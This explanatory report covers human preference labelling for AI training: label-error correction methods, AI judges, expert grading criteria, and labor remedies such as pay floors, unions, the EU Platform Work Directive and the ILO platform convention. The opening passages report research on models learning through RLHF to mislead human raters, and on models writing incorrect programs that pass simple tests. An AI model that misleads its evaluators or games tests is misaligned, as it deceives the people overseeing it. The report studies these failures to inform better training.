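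Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and higher reward no longer came with worse answers. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but training did not lower it. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who defended the missing stories as a stand-in for people who lack the time to check long documents. This fairly models a rater who cannot check anything, but a rater with three minutes can do some checking, so the original experiment is better evidence about judges who cannot verify an answer than about ordinary training. The critique weakens the programming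 result less. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of that effect.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

If a developer knows that a share ε of labels is flipped at random, it can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

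When 15 percent of the labels are wrong, the recorded label counts 1.21 times and the reversed label −0.21 times. At 40 percent, the weights are 3 and −2, so chance patterns in the data have much more influence. At 50 percent, the formula is undefined because the labels contain no information.

The developer rarely knows ε, but *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gave this method the true error rate in its tests. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) did the same in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, where they compared the method with two others that try to judge each label separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons. The table shows how often a reward model preferred the trained model's responses to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels.

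| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Correction with known error rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO trains on all the labels, then gives less weight to those that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. Neither RW-DPO nor PLC-DPO performed worse as errors increased. But RW-DPO flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others, and PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Part of their advantage may therefore come from making training more cautious in general.

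Honest disagreement sets a more fundamental limit, because a reversed label looks exactly like a minority view. Suppose careful people split 80 to 20 between two answers, and each label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. Luo and colleagues show that even a test given the true split would misclassify one label in five. The correction by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that one answer is always truly better. If a developer sets its expected error rate to 20 percent, it will treat the same 80 to 20 split as a unanimous preference.

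The second limit is systematic error. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied label errors to a feature unrelated to the true preference, as length might be. Their method reduced the error in the direction of the learned preferences by only 4 percent compared with ordinary training, whereas correct labels would have reduced it by about 74 percent.

Other papers report more success. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels to favor shorter answers, and its method outperformed earlier ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates each label's chance of error from features of the comparison. The paper created its test errors with the same general kind of model that its method fits, which made them easier to correct. A developer that doesn't know which feature misleads its raters cannot count on that advantage.

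### What still depends on paid human labels

Developers don't publish what share of their alignment training relies on paid human work. Routine comparisons are the easiest part of that work to automate. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, eight language models classified comparisons and wrote guidelines for judging them. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the assigned category 96.2 percent of the time and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. In *RLTHF*, people label mainly the comparisons that are hard for a model to judge.

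AI labels are so cheap that a developer can tolerate much random error in them. Systematic errors are a bigger concern, since one judge can apply the same bias to a million comparisons. In the 2023 study of AI judges, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But when researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time. Current judges are much better, though the three in the Google audit still often disagreed. A judge trained on human preferences may also inherit the raters' biases.

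For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgments with known answers or automatic tests. People's mistakes then enter training through the tests. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests produced incorrect programs that looked correct.

These substitutes weaken the link between a general rater's pay and a model's behavior, because less of the model's training data comes from that rater. Human work still matters. Model developers still provide most of Mercor's revenue, and they increasingly buy grading criteria written by experts.

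An error in a criterion can affect much more of the training than a bad label. One reversed label among 20,000 is a tiny part of the evidence, and correct labels on similar comparisons may outweigh it. But suppose a physician writes a criterion that rewards a wrong drug dose, and the developer uses it to score 16 answers to one prompt in each of 50 rounds of training. The mistake affects all 800 scores in the same direction. If the developer reuses the criterion for 500 prompts, the mistake affects 400,000 scores.

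Buying twice as many criteria for other prompts would not correct this one. Having a second physician check it for half an hour at $200 an hour would cost $100, or 12.5 cents for each of the 800 scores. The price at which careless preference labels are worth buying is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should spend on criteria.

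## How to choose among remedies

Competition law acts on the first link in the chain, buyers' power, while pay floors and unions act on the second, the use of that power. Having a second physician check a grading criterion acts on the fourth link, because it catches errors before training. A pay floor can help workers even if pay doesn't affect how carefully they work, but it improves the data only if the later links also hold.

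### How a pay floor can raise employment

Suppose one buyer hires all the raters in a market. It can attract 100 raters at $10 an hour, and must raise everyone's pay by $5 an hour to attract each further hundred. It gives the first raters its most valuable tasks, so an hour of work is worth $30 from the 100th rater, $25 from the 200th and $20 from the 300th.

Without a remedy, this buyer hires 200 people at $15 an hour. Hiring one more would cost about $15 for that person's pay plus $10 to give the other 200 a 5-cent raise. The $25 total equals the value of the extra hour, so the buyer stops at 200. The supply elasticity at this point is 1.5, so the basic formula also gives a wage of $15 (25 × 1.5/2.5).

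Under a $20 hourly pay floor, the buyer already has to pay everyone $20, so hiring one more person no longer raises the others' pay. The buyer keeps hiring until an extra hour of work is worth only $20 to it.

| Minimum pay | People willing to work | People worth hiring | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (buyer pays $15) | 200 | – | 200 |
| $20 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $25 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
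| $30 | 500 | 100 | 100 |

The $20 floor raises pay by a third and employment by half. At $25 the buyer employs as many people as it did without a floor, and any higher floor reduces employment below that level. If many buyers had competed for these raters, pay would already have been $20, and a $25 floor would have cut employment from 300 to 200. Whoever sets a floor therefore needs to estimate the elasticity.

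Even the well-chosen floor cuts the buyer's hourly gain after paying the raters from $3,000 to $2,250. In return, the buyer gets more labels and perhaps better ones. The two pay experiments behind the earlier rough estimate imply that raising pay from $15 to $20 would add one to two percentage points of accuracy.

The example leaves out the vendor, which can pay workers only what the developer's price allows, even if the label is worth more. If a developer pays $22 an hour and the vendor spends $4 of that on recruiting and checking, a $20 wage floor makes the vendor lose $2 an hour. The vendor would drop the project or cut back on training and review. A floor is safer when the developer writes it into the contract and raises what it pays the vendor to match.

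### Standards that buyers set for themselves

Some platforms already have pay floors. Prolific, for example, has required researchers to pay at least $8 an hour. In its 2022 sourcing guidelines, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large developers, asked companies to pay above the local living wage, pilot each task, give clear instructions and let workers raise problems. Google DeepMind worked with the nonprofit to put the guidelines into practice. Anthropic commits in its model documents to working with vendors that share its belief in fair compensation, but it doesn't specify a rate. Google once specified a rate of $15 an hour for its vendors' workers but later withdrew it.

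No leading developer appears to publish both an hourly minimum for feedback workers and the results of an outside audit. Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project, scores platforms on pay and conditions, but it cannot inspect a developer's contracts. A useful commitment would state an hourly minimum for each country, count unpaid hours, and let an auditor check the minimum against a sample of workers' payment records.

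Voluntary standards often fail inside the company that adopts them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems. It finds that companies increasingly use guidelines and toolkits, but staff often lack the training and support to apply them and often have difficulty working with outsiders such as annotators. The review covers what companies do, so it can't show whether these practices raised workers' earnings.

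The costs of other measures within a buyer's control are easier to estimate. The figures below are based on the median worker in the union survey, who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week.

| Measure | What it acts on | Illustrative cost | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for waiting | Effective pay | Eight hours a week adds 28% | Closer monitoring of idle workers |
| Paying for training | Effective pay and knowledge | Six hours before a 60-hour project adds 10% | People who take the training and leave |
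| Longer contracts | The value of keeping the job | Guaranteeing 29 hours when there is work for 25 adds 16% | Paying for skills the next project doesn't need |
| Direct employment | Markdowns taken by vendors | US payroll tax adds 7.65%, before benefits | Fewer jobs with flexible hours |
| Clearer instructions | Label errors | 40 hours of an expert's time at $60 adds 2.4 cents to each of 100,000 labels | A mistaken rule that everyone follows |

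Clear instructions have the best experimental support, since they improved accuracy far more than a bonus did in the study of building entrances, but they don't raise pay. Paying workers for the time they spend waiting for work is the most promising of the other remedies because it changes the vendor's incentives. A vendor that doesn't have to pay for waiting time has no reason to stop signing up more people than it has work for.

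Direct employment goes further by giving the firm that suffers from bad labels control over pay and time limits. Germany has debated requiring it in food delivery. In *Employees without Employers* (2026), Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracted labor in that industry, which the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has suggested. The federal government was examining a direct-employment rule in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). But the rule would make the platform the employer. In feedback work, the platform would probably be the vendor, so the developer would still be a customer.

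### Rating the buyers

Turkopticon, a site that Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched in 2008, lets Mechanical Turk workers rate requesters on matters such as pay and whether they reject work unfairly. It acts on the first link because some of a requester's power comes from workers' difficulty in finding better requesters.

*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2015) reports two experiments on the site. In the first, a worker did tasks without knowing the requesters' reputations. Working only for requesters with good reputations would have paid 40 percent more. In the second, the researchers posted tasks under employer identities with different reputations. Those with good reputations attracted work twice as fast as those with bad ones, and the work was of the same quality.

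At the pooled elasticity of 0.14, a requester would have to multiply its pay by about 140 to double its labor supply. That number is too large to take literally, but it suggests that workers care much more about whether a requester will pay them than about a few extra cents.

The second experiment was flawed because some workers noticed that the fake employers had the same creator and exposed them on Reddit, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Research Roundup Strikes Back*. That summary also calls the work for well-rated employers better because people spent longer on it, but time is a poor measure of quality, and the researchers' own abstract reports no difference in quality.

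Neither experiment shows that ratings change what buyers pay. The first compares requesters who already behaved differently, and the second measures what a requester gains from a good reputation. That gain is a reason to treat workers well, but it could also let a trusted requester pay less, since workers would still accept its tasks. A direct test would publish ratings for a random subset of requesters and track their pay rates and rejections afterwards.

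Ratings also help less when workers have few buyers to choose from. A lawyer who learns that all four vendors in a field pay late has no better one to switch to. Workers may also be afraid to post reviews, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity name restrictive non-disclosure agreements as an obstacle to collective action by data workers.

Platforms could build in much of what Turkopticon provides. In the interview with Good Authority, Suresh Naidu pointed out that Mechanical Turk workers could not sort tasks by real hourly wage. He saw no obvious reason why the site couldn't let them bargain over rates, but thought platforms tend to favor employers because employers are harder to attract than workers. A worker-owned platform would have different priorities, but Naidu warned that it would also need organized workers, because a rival that favors employers will win if it can always find people willing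 to work for less.

### Unions and associations

A union acts mainly on the second link, by bargaining for a pay floor or paid waiting time. It may also improve data directly if it lets workers report bad guidelines without fear. Nobody seems to have compared labels from unionized and non-unionized feedback workers, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

In the United States, federal law protects employees who organize, as it did the six Appen raters who got their jobs back. It does not protect independent contractors, who include most people on platforms such as Outlier. In Kenya, more than 150 workers who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT through outsourcing firms voted in May 2023 to form a content moderators' union, and data labelers later founded their own association. A vendor facing a strike in Nairobi may be able to send the tasks to another country, which weakens both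 groups in the way Naidu describes.

Software can also penalize workers for organizing without any manager deciding to. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A feedback platform that ranks people by recent activity could have the same effect.

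### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organize paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. This includes remote micro-tasks and online freelancing, according to Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive*. The directive applies to work done in the EU wherever the company is based, so an Italian who rates answers there for a Californian vendor should be covered.

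Under the directive, a court must presume that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate "direction and control", unless the platform proves otherwise. Fixed rates, time limits and screen monitoring could count as such facts, depending on national law. The directive sets no wage, but employees are entitled to whatever minimum wage their country has. Workers engaged through an intermediary must get the same protection as those the platform engages directly, if necessary by making both the platform and the intermediary liable.

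Genuinely self-employed people get only the rules on data and algorithms. A platform must tell them how its automated systems affect their pay and access to work, and it may not collect their personal data when they are neither working nor offering to work. They can also take their ratings to another platform. This last right is the most relevant to buyer power, because a rater with a good record at one vendor could use it to get work at a rival. That would raise the elasticity a little without changing the number of buyers.

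The directive does not cover raters in Kenya, India or the United States, even when they label data for a European company. It probably does not cover an AI developer that only buys from a vendor either, because the duties fall on the platform and its intermediaries.

Few Europeans had these rights in national law when the deadline passed on 2 December 2026. All but four member states missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, based on the countries indexed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A worker generally can't enforce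 a directive against a private company until national law contains it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive.

Spain's experience suggests that passing a law won't be enough. EUobserver reports that Glovo, the country's largest delivery platform, kept using self-employed riders after Spain made delivery riders employees in 2021. Research described in Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* found that one platform made cosmetic changes and tolerated rented accounts, yet had faced no penalty after a year. The authorities have since sought about €450 million from Glovo. Feedback work would be harder to police, because a labor inspector can stop a rider in the street but can't see who is using an Outlier account.

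### The ILO convention and Kenyan courts

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labeling among the jobs the treaty covers. The vote was 406 to 8. The United States voted against the treaty, and the United Kingdom was among those that abstained.

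The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to ensure that platforms pay what they owe in full and on time. Workers can ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions, and for a review if a platform withholds pay or suspends them. These protections would help with several complaints about Outlier. But only employees must receive the minimum wage and have their expenses covered. For other workers, governments need only consider setting a minimum rate of pay.

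Much therefore depends on who counts as an employee. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a contract calling someone self-employed doesn't settle the question if the facts show otherwise. De Stefano helped the workers' side during the negotiations, but the treaty's wording supports this reading, since it directs countries to be guided mainly by the facts of the work and its payment. The treaty is weaker on contracts that choose a distant legal system, which should only "preferably" follow the law of the place where the work is done. Countries may also exclude limited categories of platform or worker when they face substantial problems.

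The treaty was not in force anywhere in December 2026, because it takes effect a year after two countries ratify it. Even then, it binds only the countries that have ratified it. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a law firm's note for employers, describes ratification as unlikely in the United States and more likely in Europe. If Kenya ratified, its duties under the treaty would extend to Kenyans who work for foreign platforms.

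For now, Kenyan workers rely on domestic employment law and the courts. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed content moderators hired through outsourcing firms to sue Meta in Kenya. This matters for feedback work because the court refused to let a foreign client avoid trial by having no office in the country. But it did not find that Meta owed the moderators anything. The moderators also had conventional jobs with outsourcing firms, whereas a freelancer on a task platform would first have to prove that they were an employee. A bill introduced in the Kenyan Senate in 2024 proposed to make the outsourcing firm, instead of its client, responsible for workers' claims, which would undo much of what the moderators had won.

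### Competition law and buyer power

Competition authorities can act on the first link, but mostly against mergers and secret agreements. American law does not forbid a company from paying badly or from having buyer power that it gained fairly. The EU's founding treaty also lists unfair purchase prices among the abuses of a dominant position. But an authority must first prove dominance, which would be hard without reliable data on market shares.

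The 2023 US merger guidelines apply to mergers between buyers of labor as well as between sellers. In 2022, a federal judge stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would probably have lowered authors' advances for likely bestsellers. The ruling is a good precedent for expert graders because it protected a small and often well-paid group. A merger of two vendors that recruit most of the physicians who grade AI answers could raise the same concern.

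Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale shows the limits of merger review. Meta reportedly bought non-voting shares, which US law does not require buyers to report to the authorities before a deal. The authorities can still challenge the purchase afterwards, because US law prohibits buying any part of a company's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. EU merger review applies only when the buyer gains control, though some countries, including Germany, can also examine smaller stakes. Because the deal barely changed concentration among developers, blocking it would have done little for feedback workers' pay.

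Secret agreements are a more promising target. If vendors agreed on what to pay raters or promised not to recruit each other's workers, US prosecutors could treat it as a crime. In 2025 the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to poach employees. The Commission found that Delivery Hero's minority stake in Glovo at the time had helped the two companies collude. Authorities could look for similar collusion wherever a developer owns part of a vendor that also serves its rivals.

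The same laws can put workers at legal risk when they act together. Some of Mercor's contractors wanted to boycott the Nova project over its lower pay. Employees may do this under an exemption for labor disputes, but in 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that self-employed lawyers in Washington had illegally fixed prices when they jointly refused to represent poor defendants until their fees rose. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the exemption could cover jockeys even if they were contractors. That ruling binds only courts in part of New England and Puerto Rico, so contractors elsewhere still run a risk. The law is clearer in the EU, where, under guidelines from 2022, the Commission does not apply its ban on cartels to collective agreements on working conditions by self-employed people who work alone through digital labor platforms.

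### Objections from buyers and vendors

Employers fought the ILO treaty from the start. OnLabor reports that a preparatory meeting in 2022 ended without conclusions after strong employer opposition and a late-night walkout. In the later talks, employers' representatives sought more flexible rules. Their concern about flexibility has some merit. Someone who rates answers between hospital appointments may prefer an irregular gig to a job with fixed shifts, and a vendor that pays for waiting time may let fewer people log in whenever they like.

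A stronger objection to a national pay floor is that it gives vendors a reason to hire elsewhere, so the people it was meant to protect may lose the work. Scale closed Remotasks in Kenya, and moderation work for Meta moved from Kenya to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits. The risk is greatest for general English-language rating and much smaller when a developer wants Italian speakers' judgments or needs someone licensed to practice medicine in Ohio. A floor written into the developer's contract and adjusted for each country would still apply if the work moved.

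Vendors can also argue that higher wages will speed up replacement by AI. In the union survey, 36 percent of respondents already believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A label that takes two minutes costs 50 cents at $15 an hour and 67 cents at $20. If a model can produce an equally good label for a cent, the developer has ample reason to switch at either wage. The higher wage changes the decision only where an automated label, including human checks, costs between 50 and 67 cents. Buyers who make this objection could support it by showing how much of their work falls in that range.
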